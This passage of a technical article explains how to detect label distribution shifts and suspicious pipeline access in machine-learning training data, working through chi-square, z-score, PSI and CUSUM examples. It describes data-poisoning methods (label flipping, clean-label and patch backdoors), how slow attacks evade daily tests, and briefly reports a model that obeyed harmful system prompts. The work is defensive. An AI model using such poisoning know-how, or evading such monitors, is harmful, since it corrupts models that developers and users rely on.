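# Detecting label distribution shift and unusual pipeline access in machine-learning training data

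## Labels, pipelines and the ways training data goes wrong

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that come with answers, called labels. An example might be a photograph, an email or a chatbot's reply, and a label might be a class name, a score, or a record of which of two replies a person preferred. A change in the labels or the examples changes what the model learns. Such changes are common. Some reflect changes in the world, some come from faulty software, and a few are deliberate.

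Two kinds of monitoring can catch these problems. One compares the label distribution, meaning the share of examples that carry each label, with a baseline the team trusts, which can be earlier data or a set of fixed shares. A change in those shares is a label distribution shift, whatever its cause. The other looks for unusual activity in the training pipeline, the chain of steps that brings data from its origin to a training run. It relies on the access log, which records which identity read, wrote, copied or deleted which data, and when. The system logs each action under the identity whose credentials were used, which can be a person, an AI agent or a service account (the credentials a program uses).

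### From photograph to training run

Curators publish many large image datasets as lists of web addresses, and scripts download the pictures from those addresses. Whoever controls an address therefore controls the picture. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace a photograph labelled "dog", for example, with a different picture, while the list stays the same. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA and other security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls this split-view poisoning. It estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 for many datasets, and $60 in some cases.

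In the next step, labelling, a crowd worker looks at the picture and picks "dog" from a menu, following an annotation guide that covers awkward cases such as wolves. Alternatively, a teacher model, an existing model whose outputs serve as labels, does the same job. Either way, Dey and Islam (2026) point out in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that the label often comes from somewhere the model's owner does not control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms on which the AI company Anthropic gathers human feedback, and outside vendors did the vetting.

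Cleaning scripts then remove duplicates, discard unreadable files and join the table of labels to the table of pictures. Anyone who edits these scripts can change thousands of labels without opening an image. AI agents increasingly do this kind of editing. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases.

A picture and its label are usually stored separately, and anyone with write permission can alter either. That might be an engineer, a service account with broader rights than it needs, or an intruder with stolen credentials. A later program splits the data into a training set and held-out sets for validation and testing. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) warns that when a fault enters before the split, a held-out set is likely to contain it too, so the retrained model passes validation but may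 still do much worse in production.

Finally, loading code reads the pictures in batches, often samples them, and may crop or mirror them to add variety (data augmentation). Mistakes in this code don't change the stored data. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) recalled a change to the augmentation code that swapped two variables. Training accuracy was high, but a reviewer caught the bug by reading the code, and the engineer saw no other way the team would have found it. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives a simpler example, a bug in the code that samples today's data for tomorrow's model.

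### What can move in the data

Write x for an example and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in it. The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(y) is the distribution of labels, p(x | y) is the distribution of examples within a class, p(x) is the distribution of examples regardless of label, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given example. Three types of shift are defined by which of these terms changes.

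In the strict sense, label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed. The standard example is a hypothetical pneumonia model from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The model was trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The label shift assumption suits cases where the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms.

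Label shift can still change p(y | x), the probability of a label given an example's features. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or about 0.8%. If the true rate rises to 5%, that chance becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, even though no doctor has changed how they diagnose.

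In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide that accompanies a data-evaluation software library, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then deployed in heavy fog. Trucks in fog should still be labelled as trucks, but the detector's training data contained few of them. Covariate shift can also change the label shares. Suppose 20% of indoor photographs and 50% of park photographs show dogs. In a collection that is 60% indoor and 40% park, 32% of the photographs show dogs. If the mix changes to 20% indoor and 80% park, that share rises to 44%, even though the labelling rules haven't changed.

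Relabelling changes which labels the same kind of example receives, so p(y | x) changes while the examples stay the same. Suppose a forum labels posts "acceptable" or "abusive", and out of 1,000 posts, 100 are plainly abusive and 200 are mildly rude. Under the old annotation guide, mildly rude posts are acceptable, so 10% of posts are labelled "abusive". Under a new guide, they are abusive, so the share rises to 30% even though the posts are the same. The "abusive" class now also contains a different mix of posts, which label shift would not produce.

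Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, and relabelling is a form of what many writers call concept shift or concept drift. According to DataEval, real events often mix these types. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which concerns estimating class shares in new, unlabelled data, concludes that under its assumptions nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift by the data alone. Training data does come with labels, which may help, but the labels themselves may have changed.

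### Three causes

The same type of shift can have different causes. The simplest is a change in the world, such as an epidemic, a shop's expansion into a new country, or new slang among users. In that case the new data is correct, and a team that "repaired" it would throw away information.

Second, the pipeline may have changed or broken. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024) defines a data bug as a systematic error or flaw in the pipeline that makes data incorrect, inconsistent or misleading. Pipeline changes also include a new annotation guide, which may be an improvement, and an upstream supplier's switch from miles to kilometres, an example NSA gives.

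Two similar bugs in the script that joins pictures to labels can have very different effects on the label totals. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures, 4,000 of them dogs, and the script discards any file whose name ends in capital letters. If only one camera writes such names, and its pictures are 1,000 of the dogs, the share of dogs falls from 40% to 33%. Suppose instead that the script matches pictures to labels by row number, and drops one unreadable picture near the top but keeps its label. Every later picture then receives the label of the picture before it, which ruins the dataset but changes each label's total by at most one.

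Well-resourced developers make these mistakes too. Anthropic disclosed in the system card (a published safety report) for its Claude 4 models that it had mistakenly left out the only finetuning dataset containing harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model). It found the omission while investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed such prompts, though it did not think the omission was the only cause. Counting the examples from each source dataset would have revealed the omission. Anthropic also traced some odd behaviour to about 150,000 transcripts from its published research, which had entered the pretraining data without the prompts that explained their fictional setting. An early version of the model then produced details from the fiction as if they were real.

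The same training error can also affect more than one model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that Anthropic reported in its Claude Mythos model. The reward function, which scores the model's behaviour in training, had access to about 8% of the model's chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering. The same error had already affected two other models.

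Training data can also go wrong through tampering. The NSA suggests using speed to distinguish tampering from ordinary drift, since slow change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. Speed seems a weak guide to cause, because a broken join also takes effect overnight, an epidemic can multiply a diagnosis within weeks, and an attacker can work slowly, altering a few labels a day.

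### Kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts these attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which may be the examples, their labels or the training code.

Label flipping changes labels but leaves the examples untouched. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters examples while their labels stay plausible. NIST considers this realistic when the attacker doesn't control the labelling, as when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the labels. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the classic attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them as a target class, and the model learns to assign that class to any image with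 the patch.

Crude label flipping lowers overall accuracy, so ordinary testing tends to expose it. But a backdoored model can score well on every normal input, so *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for also reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted test inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wanted. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), this rate is the fraction of malicious records carrying the trigger that the model classifies as benign.

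These categories overlap. The FLIP attack installs a backdoor by changing only labels. Dey and Islam reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten equally sized classes. When they flipped 1,500 labels (3%), the trained model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the source class as the attacker's class. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

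The flips do, however, change the label counts. In the version that turns dogs into cats, 1,416 of the flips were applied to dog images and 1,499 changed the label to "cat". The "cat" class therefore grows from 5,000 images to about 6,500, or from 10% to 13% of the dataset, and "dog" shrinks to about 7%. Anyone comparing those shares with a trusted baseline would have reason to look further.

### Why watch both the data and the access

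Suppose a team sees that jump in cats on a Tuesday morning. The count shows that the labels changed, but not who changed them or whether the cause was a new batch of cat pictures or an attack. The access log might show that one labelling account, which normally writes 100 labels a night, wrote 1,500 on Monday. The team then knows which account wrote the labels and when, but not whether they are wrong, since the account may have been correcting old mistakes. Somebody has to look at the 1,500 pictures to decide, and the team can use both records to find them.

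Logs can miss problems too. A crowd worker who mislabels on purpose uses the same screen and credentials as an honest colleague, so each entry looks ordinary. Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web describes a case in which, for eleven months, a flag meant for internal use switched off the blocking of biological-weapons content on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, and with it the recording of the flagged traffic.

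Several kinds of tampering don't show up in label shares. In the table, a hash is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change.

| Tampering | Effect on label shares | Where evidence may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping labels in equal numbers, such as 500 dogs to "cat" and 500 cats to "dog" | None | Writes to the label table; labels that do not fit their pictures |
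| Flipping a handful of labels to change a few chosen predictions | Too small to separate from chance | The same places |
| Altering stored pictures and keeping their labels (clean-label poisoning) | None | Writes to image storage; changed hashes |
| Editing the loading code | None in the stored data | The code's revision history; counts taken on loaded batches |
| Replacing a picture at its web address before download | None | A hash that no longer matches the curator's |

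Clean-label poisoning leaves label counts unchanged only when the attacker modifies examples already in the dataset. Adding new examples raises the count for their class, and NIST observes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that also change labels.

Replacing a picture at its source is hard for either kind of monitoring to detect, because the change happens on somebody else's server and the owner's access log records a normal download. The NSA recommends that curators publish a hash with every item on their list and that downloaders discard any file that doesn't match. This works only if the curator computed the hash before the picture was replaced.

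## Testing a batch of labels against a baseline

When 1,500 flipped labels raise a class from 10% of a dataset to 13%, the change is obvious from the class counts. Smaller changes are harder to judge because label shares also vary by chance from one batch to the next. To distinguish a real shift from chance variation, a team first has to decide what to count. It then has to choose a detection method, a threshold, a reference dataset and the conditions for raising an alert, according to the documentation of Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software.

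### What to count, and against what

A team can count labels per batch, source, annotator or dataset version. A change is easiest to detect in the smallest unit that contains all of it. Suppose a dataset of traffic sounds has 6,720 clips, including 182 of trucks, and three annotators each label a third of the dataset, with about 61 truck clips each. If one annotator labels 48 of their truck clips as cars, the total truck count falls by about a quarter, from 182 to 134. That annotator's own count falls from 61 to 13, which is much harder to explain by chance. But if the same 48 errors are spread evenly over ten daily batches, each batch has about 13 truck labels instead of 18, and a count that low occurs by chance more than one time in ten.

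Counts per annotator are comparable only if annotators receive similar material. Someone who labels recordings from a freight route will report more trucks than a colleague who labels a shopping street, and both may be right. Assigning clips at random removes this problem. Without random assignment, the team can compare each annotator with colleagues who worked on the same source.

Comparing two versions of the same dataset does not require a statistical test. If version 2 contains the same clips as version 1 but 48 fewer truck labels, somebody changed at least 48 labels. The number could be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Statistical tests are for new data, where the true number of trucks is unknown and would vary between batches anyway.

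If the baseline is a set of fixed shares, such as quotas the team set when it designed the dataset, only the new batch varies by chance. Shares estimated from earlier data also vary by chance, which makes small changes harder to detect. The earlier data must also be trustworthy, because if an attacker has already flipped labels in it, a new batch with the same flips will match the baseline.

### Tests and distances

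Suppose class i makes up a share p_i of the baseline labels. A new batch of n labels contains O_i labels of that class, a share of q_i = O_i / n. If the label distribution has not changed, the expected count is E_i = n p_i.

Pearson's chi-square combines the gaps between observed and expected counts over all k classes:

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i

If the labels are independent draws from the baseline shares, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The team uses that distribution to calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a value at least this large. Raising an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per test. The approximation is poor when expected counts are very small, and a common rule of thumb is that each class should have an expected count of at least five.

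When the baseline is a sample, the team needs the two-sample version of the test. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) presents it as a table with one row of class counts for each dataset. The expected counts come from the pooled totals, the sum runs over both rows, and the degrees of freedom are again k − 1.

Chi-square gives one answer for all the classes together. A per-class z-score instead measures how far each class is from its expected count, in standard deviations:

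z_i = (O_i − n p_i) / √(n p_i (1 − p_i))

An alarm set at three standard deviations in either direction has a false-alarm rate of about 0.27% for one class, or about 1.6% for six classes checked together. Alternatively, the team can choose an overall false-alarm rate and divide it by the number of classes to get the rate for each class. This is the Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used to combine several tests into one. For an overall rate of 5% and six classes, the alarm threshold is about 2.64 standard deviations. Testing every new batch produces more false alarms, which need to be handled as part of monitoring over time.

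The other common measures are distances. They describe how large a change is, and they have no false-alarm rate until someone works one out. The simplest is the largest change in any single class's share, known as the L-infinity or Chebyshev distance:

L∞ = max |q_i − p_i|

TensorFlow Data Validation, Google's open-source library for checking machine-learning data, uses this measure for categories. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* documents a version of the library that runs inside a database. That version's default cut-off is 0.3, so some category's share must move by 30 percentage points to be flagged. Users can set a stricter value. *Drift Detection with TensorFlow Data Validation*, an example notebook on notebook.community, uses 0.05 for one column.

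The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a model:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The logarithm makes the index respond to relative changes, so a rare class that shrinks by half adds more to it than a common class that loses the same number of examples. The index is infinite if a class disappears, so software adds a small constant to each share.

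Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average, m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2:

JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

It runs from 0 for identical class shares to 1 for datasets with no class in common. Some tools report its square root instead, so a cut-off taken from one tool may be badly wrong in another.

Tests and distances differ in practice mainly in how they respond to batch size. *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from the monitoring tool NannyML, lists false positives and dependence on sample size as characteristics of chi-square. With ten million labels, a class that moves from 10% to 10.03% is more than three standard deviations from its baseline. The change is probably real, but few teams would want an alert for it.

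Distances have the opposite weakness, since a fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for the amount of chance variation to expect. When nothing has changed, PSI against known shares averages roughly (k − 1) / n for k classes and n labels. With six equally common classes and a batch of 50 labels, the average is 0.1, which is also the conventional cut-off, so an ordinary batch often exceeds it. With 6,720 labels, the average is 0.0007, and the cut-off is about sixty times the value that PSI would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

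A team can use simulation to choose a cut-off with a known false-alarm rate for any distance measure. It draws several thousand artificial batches of the same size as the real one from the baseline label shares, computes each batch's distance from the baseline, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% (or 1%) of the simulated distances exceed. This seems better than using a tool's default cut-off, and it takes a few lines of code.

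### What monitoring teams use

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic publications and 36 pieces of "gray literature", such as company documentation, blogs and preprints. Only eleven of these 136 sources appear in its list of methods for label drift. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the most common method, with four sources. Two sources use the related Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of shares directly instead of comparing each with their average. Chi-square and the L-infinity distance have one source each, Microsoft's documentation in both cases. No source is listed as using PSI for labels, although nine use it for changes in a model's inputs.

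These counts are a rough guide at best. The review covers models in production, where true labels often arrive late or never, and it mostly uses "label drift" to mean shifts in a model's predictions. It also leaves out work on large language models. A method's popularity is weak evidence of its performance, since only 13% of the sources evaluated their approach in an industrial setting and 24% proposed a solution without a formal evaluation. Naveed and colleagues list setting thresholds by hand among the burdens that several approaches place on engineers. This burden is larger than it looks, because the choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of measure.

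### An attack on 48 truck labels

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests the effect of changing labels in a small class. Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The hypothetical attacker can edit the label file and wants the model to mistake trucks for cars. Dahme changed 48 truck labels to "car", left the recordings unchanged, and trained the network three times from different random starting points.

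The poisoned models classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 100%. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. In a second version, Dahme also added a small bright square to the poisoned spectrograms (pictures of the sound) as a backdoor trigger. The model mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars with or without the square, so the label changes alone caused the errors.

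Dahme argues that overall accuracy could never have revealed much, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Let s_c be the share of test examples in class c and a_c the model's accuracy on that class. Overall accuracy is then

A = Σ s_c a_c

If the attack lowers accuracy on trucks from a to a′ and leaves the other classes alone, overall accuracy falls by s_truck (a − a′), where s_truck is the trucks' share of the test set. Since a − a′ cannot exceed 1, the fall cannot exceed that share, which is about 2.7 percentage points if the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset. Similarly, if a disease makes up 0.5% of a set of scans, a model could miss every case and its overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

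The bound correctly limits how much the targeted class can contribute to the loss in overall accuracy. Dahme's wording is too broad because it applies the bound to any attack method. An attack that also damages other classes can lower overall accuracy by more. Flipping labels to "car", for example, could in principle damage the car class, which makes up most of the data.

The experimental results call for more caution. Dahme acknowledges testing only one compact model, and that the training set held only about 182 trucks. The 48 flips therefore affected about a quarter of the class, a much heavier attack than one would guess from the headline rate of 0.5%. That rate is a share of all 9,600 recordings. If the training set held about 6,720 of them, as the truck counts imply, the flips were 0.7% of its labels. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 39 trucks, so each truck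 changes the attack success rate by more than two percentage points.

The size of the effect is also surprising. After the attack, 134 of the 182 training trucks still had the right label, and the training set has only slightly more bicycles than that. Dahme attributes the effect to too few correctly labelled trucks remaining for the model to learn the class. Yet about three in four recordings that sound like a truck would still have been labelled "truck". Trucks and cars may sound alike enough that the model predicts "car" for both because cars are far more numerous, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

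The 2% poisoning condition also looks impossible as described, because Dahme reports flipping 192 truck labels in a training set that had about 182 trucks.

Without the attack, the model mistook about 0% of trucks for cars. If it recognised nearly all trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%, because trucks have a 2.7% share. Accuracy could stay at 87.6% only if the clean model already misclassified most trucks as something else, such as buses, or if the poisoned models did better on other vehicles. Dahme doesn't report the clean model's accuracy on trucks. The paper describes a loss of up to 2.9 points as smaller than the normal variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation.

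So the study is weak evidence that 48 flips are generally enough to destroy a class. But the bound's arithmetic doesn't depend on the study, and it is reason enough not to rely on overall accuracy. Dahme recommends checking accuracy class by class, setting alerts on label shares, and signing and hashing data files. The experiment didn't include the label alerts, but the published counts are detailed enough to work out how they would have performed.

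### Counting the trucks

This example uses a training set of 6,720 clips, with 182 trucks, 182 buses, 420 trams, 175 motorcycles, 154 bicycles and 5,607 cars. The car count is the remainder after subtracting the other classes, because Dahme's class counts are rounded and add up to slightly more than the stated total. The attack lowers the number of trucks to 134 and raises the number of cars to 5,655.

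We first assume that the baseline shares are known exactly. The standard deviation of the truck count is √(182 × 0.973), or about 13.3, so the truck z-score is −48 / 13.3 = −3.6. The car class gains the same 48 labels, but its z-score is only +1.6 because a count of several thousand varies much more by chance.

Only the two changed classes contribute to the chi-square statistic. Trucks add 48² / 182 = 12.7 and cars add 48² / 5,607 = 0.4, for a total of 13.1. With five degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.02. This is much larger than the z-score's p-value of about 0.0003 because the chi-square test also allows for chance variation in the four classes that didn't change.

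The distances are all tiny. The largest difference is 48 / 6,720, or 0.007. PSI is 0.002, nearly all of it from trucks, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0004.

| Measure | Value | Usual threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck z-score | −3.6 | ±3 | Yes |
| Chi-square, six classes | 13.1 (p ≈ 0.02) | p < 0.05 | Yes |
| Chi-square, six classes | 13.1 (p ≈ 0.02) | p < 0.01 | No |
| L-infinity | 0.007 | 0.05 (example notebook) | No |
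| L-infinity | 0.007 | 0.3 (Google Cloud default) | No |
| PSI | 0.002 | 0.1 | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0004 | 0.3 (Google Cloud default) | No |

The distances are well below their cut-offs, and a larger attack of this kind wouldn't be much easier to detect. Even if every truck label became "car", the largest difference would be 0.027, below the notebook's cut-off of 0.05. PSI would reach 0.1 only after 178 of the 182 trucks had been relabelled. As with the accuracy bound, this is because a class with a small share can't move a measure of absolute change by more than that share.

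PSI would detect the attack with a stricter cut-off. In a batch of this size, a cut-off of about 0.0016 has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the attack exceeds it. A stricter cut-off works less well for the L-infinity distance. The car share alone has a standard deviation of 0.0045 in batches of 6,720, so about one unchanged batch in eight shows a difference of 0.007 or more in at least one class. Any cut-off low enough to catch the missing trucks would also flag those batches. For rare classes, a z-score per class therefore seems the best of the five measures. It also shows which class changed, giving an investigator a starting point.

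Now suppose that the baseline is an earlier sample, also of 6,720 clips and also with 182 trucks. Both counts now vary by chance. The pooled truck share is (182 + 134) / 13,440, or 2.35%, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two shares is

√(0.0235 × 0.9765 × 2 / 6,720) ≈ 0.0026

The difference of 0.0071 is then only 2.7 standard deviations, which is below a threshold of 3 and barely above the Bonferroni threshold of 2.64. The two-sample chi-square statistic falls to 7.5, with a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant at any usual threshold. The evidence for the same 48 flips has gone from fairly strong to doubtful. A larger baseline restores most of the lost sensitivity. With ten times as many earlier clips and the same truck share, the z-score is back to −3.5.

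These figures also assume that the labels are independent, which traffic recordings may not be. If every passing vehicle produced two clips, the batch would contain half as much independent information, and the z-score against known shares would fall from −3.6 to about −2.6. Teams can check by measuring how much class shares varied between earlier, trusted batches. If they varied more than the formula predicts, teams should use the measured variation instead.

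Counting each annotator's labels separately can make a shift easier to detect. If one of the three annotators made all 48 changes, that person's truck count is 6.2 standard deviations below the baseline.

### Batch size and the smallest detectable change

This attack produces a z-score of −3.6 on average, but the score varies by batch. If a batch happened to contain 195 trucks before the flips, 147 would remain, only 2.6 standard deviations below the expected 182. With an alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations and known baseline shares, the test would detect roughly 75% of such attacks. If the baseline shares were instead estimated from a sample the same size as the batch, it would detect only about 40%.

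A team can turn this calculation around and ask how large a drop it could detect reliably. Let p be the baseline share, q the share after the drop, and n the batch size. The alarm goes off when the share in the batch falls more than 3√(p(1 − p) / n) below p. After the drop, the share in the batch varies around q with standard deviation √(q(1 − q) / n). To fall below the alarm line 80% of the time, q must lie 0.84 of those standard deviations below it. The smallest drop that the test detects with 80% power is therefore

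p − q = [3√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))] / √n

Since q appears on both sides, the quickest way to solve this is to guess a value and iterate. The results below are for a class with a 2.7% share, and the last column uses the two-sample version of the calculation.

| Batch size | Expected trucks | Smallest detectable loss, known shares | Smallest detectable loss, equal-sized baseline sample |
|---|---|---|---|
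| 1,000 | 27 | 18 (66%) | 22 (80%) |
| 6,720 | 182 | 50 (27%) | 66 (36%) |
| 50,000 | 1,354 | 138 (10%) | 190 (14%) |
| 500,000 | 13,542 | 439 (3%) | 617 (5%) |

The smallest detectable loss from a rare class depends mostly on the expected number of examples in that class. With c expected examples and known baseline shares, it is roughly 3.8 / √c of the class, and slightly less than that when c is small. Detecting a 10% loss of trucks, for example, takes about 1,400 expected trucks, whether they come from 50,000 traffic recordings or from a smaller collection made at a freight depot. A team worried about a particular rare class can therefore count it over a longer period or deliberately collect more of it.

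Rabanser and colleagues found a similar dependence on sample size in experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They removed 10%, 50% or all of one class out of ten and tested for a change at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Their best overall detector detected the removal in 7% of trials with 100 new examples, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The detector used a classifier's output because it assumed the new data had no labels, which made detection harder than it would be from label counts. Testing the labels directly should work better, though a 10% loss from a class of 100 examples would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

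Larger batches help less against an attacker who needs a fixed number of flips. As the batch grows from 6,720 to 500,000 clips, the smallest detectable loss falls from 27% of the class to 3%, but the number of labels in that loss rises from 50 to 439. A large dataset therefore makes it easy to detect an attack that must corrupt a quarter of a class, as Dahme's did. But adding data makes it harder to detect, by counting, an attack that needs only a few dozen flips, such as one meant to change the model's answer on a handful of chosen inputs.

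## Monitoring label counts over time

A team that receives new labels every day has to repeat its tests every day, so false alarms accumulate. An attacker can also evade daily tests by spreading a few dozen label flips over several weeks so that no single day looks unusual.

### The cost of testing every day

Suppose 20 sources each deliver labels in six classes every day, and a team tests every class from every source daily at a 1% false-alarm rate. Those 120 tests produce an average of 1.2 false alarms a day, or about 440 a year, when nothing has changed. The people who investigate the alarms will probably stop taking them seriously.

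If a team adds each day's labels to a running total and repeats a chi-square test on it, chance will eventually push the p-value below 0.05, even if the label distribution hasn't changed. The test's guarantee on false positives holds only if the team runs it once, as Lindon and Malek (2020) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, now applied to all 120 tests. To get one false alarm every 100 days, each test needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01 / 120, or about 0.00008, which puts the threshold at 3.9 standard deviations. A class that normally receives 27 of a source's 1,000 labels would have to lose about 20 of them in one day to trigger an alarm.

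The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when several series change together. It sorts the 120 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is below 0.05 × r / 120, and flags the series with the r smallest p-values. A series that changes alone is flagged only if its p-value is below about 0.0004, but six that change together are all flagged if each p-value is below 0.0025. This suits faults that affect many classes at once, such as a broken join.

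The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged series that haven't changed. On a day when nothing has changed, every flag is false, so a 5% limit allows a false alarm about once every 20 days. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove a general version of this in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. If a monitor's average time to its first false alarm is finite, a team that waits for an alarm while nothing changes is certain to get one, and every flag the monitor raises will be false.

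### Adding up small losses

Correcting for multiple tests raises the alarm threshold, which makes slow tampering harder to catch. Suppose a label averages 27 of 1,000 examples a day, and an attacker relabels three of those 27 each day for 16 days, 48 in all. The daily count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.027 × 0.973), or 5.1, so the average z-score during the attack is −3 / 5.1, or about −0.6. An alarm set at three standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of going off on any given day. Even the 16-day total would average only 2.3 standard deviations below its expected value, which is still short of the threshold.

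A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these small deviations. To detect falls in a class, the team calculates

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) − z_t − k)

where z_t is the day's z-score and k is an allowance that the team subtracts each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The team raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set the allowance to half the shift that the chart is meant to detect, which here gives k ≈ 0.3. A day with 22 labels then adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a day with 30 subtracts about 0.9.

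Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average run length (ARL), the average number of days until an alarm:

ARL = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the average daily change in the sum, ignoring the floor at zero. On normal days Δ is −0.3. With h = 5, b is 6.166 and the average time between false alarms is (40.4 − 3.7 − 1) / 0.18, or about 199 days. During the attack Δ is 0.585 − 0.3 = 0.285, and the average time to detection is (0.03 + 3.51 − 1) / 0.162, or 15.7 days, by which time the attacker has made 47 of the 48 flips.

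Lowering the threshold to 4 saves about three days but doubles the false alarms. The table also shows the results when the team runs the same check on all 120 series.

| Threshold | Days between false alarms, one series | False alarms a day, 120 series | Average days to detect the attack | Flips by then, if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 37 |
| 5 | 199 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 47 |
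| 8 | 1,320 | 0.09 | 26 | 78 |
| 12 | 14,900 | 0.008 | 40 | 120 |

At a threshold of 4, the 120 series produce as many false alarms as the daily tests did. At 12, false alarms are rare enough to investigate properly, but the monitor would usually miss an attack that stopped after 16 days. At 5, it would catch roughly 60% of these 16-day attacks by their last day. A team that is especially worried about one class can give that class a lower threshold.

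The figures cover only falls. Detecting rises as well requires a second sum for each series, which roughly doubles the false alarms. The formula also assumes normally distributed data, and counts near 27 are slightly skewed, so false alarms should be somewhat rarer than the table shows for falls and somewhat more common for rises. The figures can be checked against published tables, but those can contain errors too. For a threshold of 6 and an allowance of 0.25, the statistics software company SAS gives a one-sided run length of 350.80 days. This looks like a misprint, because SAS's two-sided figure of 125.40 implies a one-sided figure of about 250.8, which agrees with Siegmund's formula.

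When a CUSUM raises an alarm, the last day the sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. This gives an investigator a range of dates to check in the access log.

### Tests that are valid at any time

A CUSUM limits the average rate of false alarms, but it will raise one if it runs long enough. Other sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team looks at the data. They work like a series of bets against the baseline. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth, and each label multiplies that wealth by the label's probability under a rival hypothesis divided by its probability under the baseline.

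In the slow attack, the baseline share is 0.027 and the natural rival is 0.024. Each label in the class multiplies the wealth by 0.024 / 0.027 = 0.889, and every other label multiplies it by 0.976 / 0.973 = 1.00308. If the baseline is right, the average multiplier is 0.027 × 0.889 + 0.973 × 1.00308 = 1, so the bet is fair. A sequence of fair bets like this is called a test martingale. An e-process is a more general version whose expected value under the baseline never exceeds one, whenever the team stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the baseline that the wealth ever reaches 1/u is at most u. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 5%.

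On a day with 24 labels in the class, the wealth grows by a factor of 0.889²⁴ × 1.00308⁹⁷⁶, or about 1.19. At that rate it reaches 20 in about 17 days, one day after the attack ends.

This bet requires a guess at the new share. Lindon and Malek avoid the guess by averaging over many possible shares for all classes at once. Their statistic after n labels is

O_n = [B(α + S) / B(α)] / Π p_i^(S_i)

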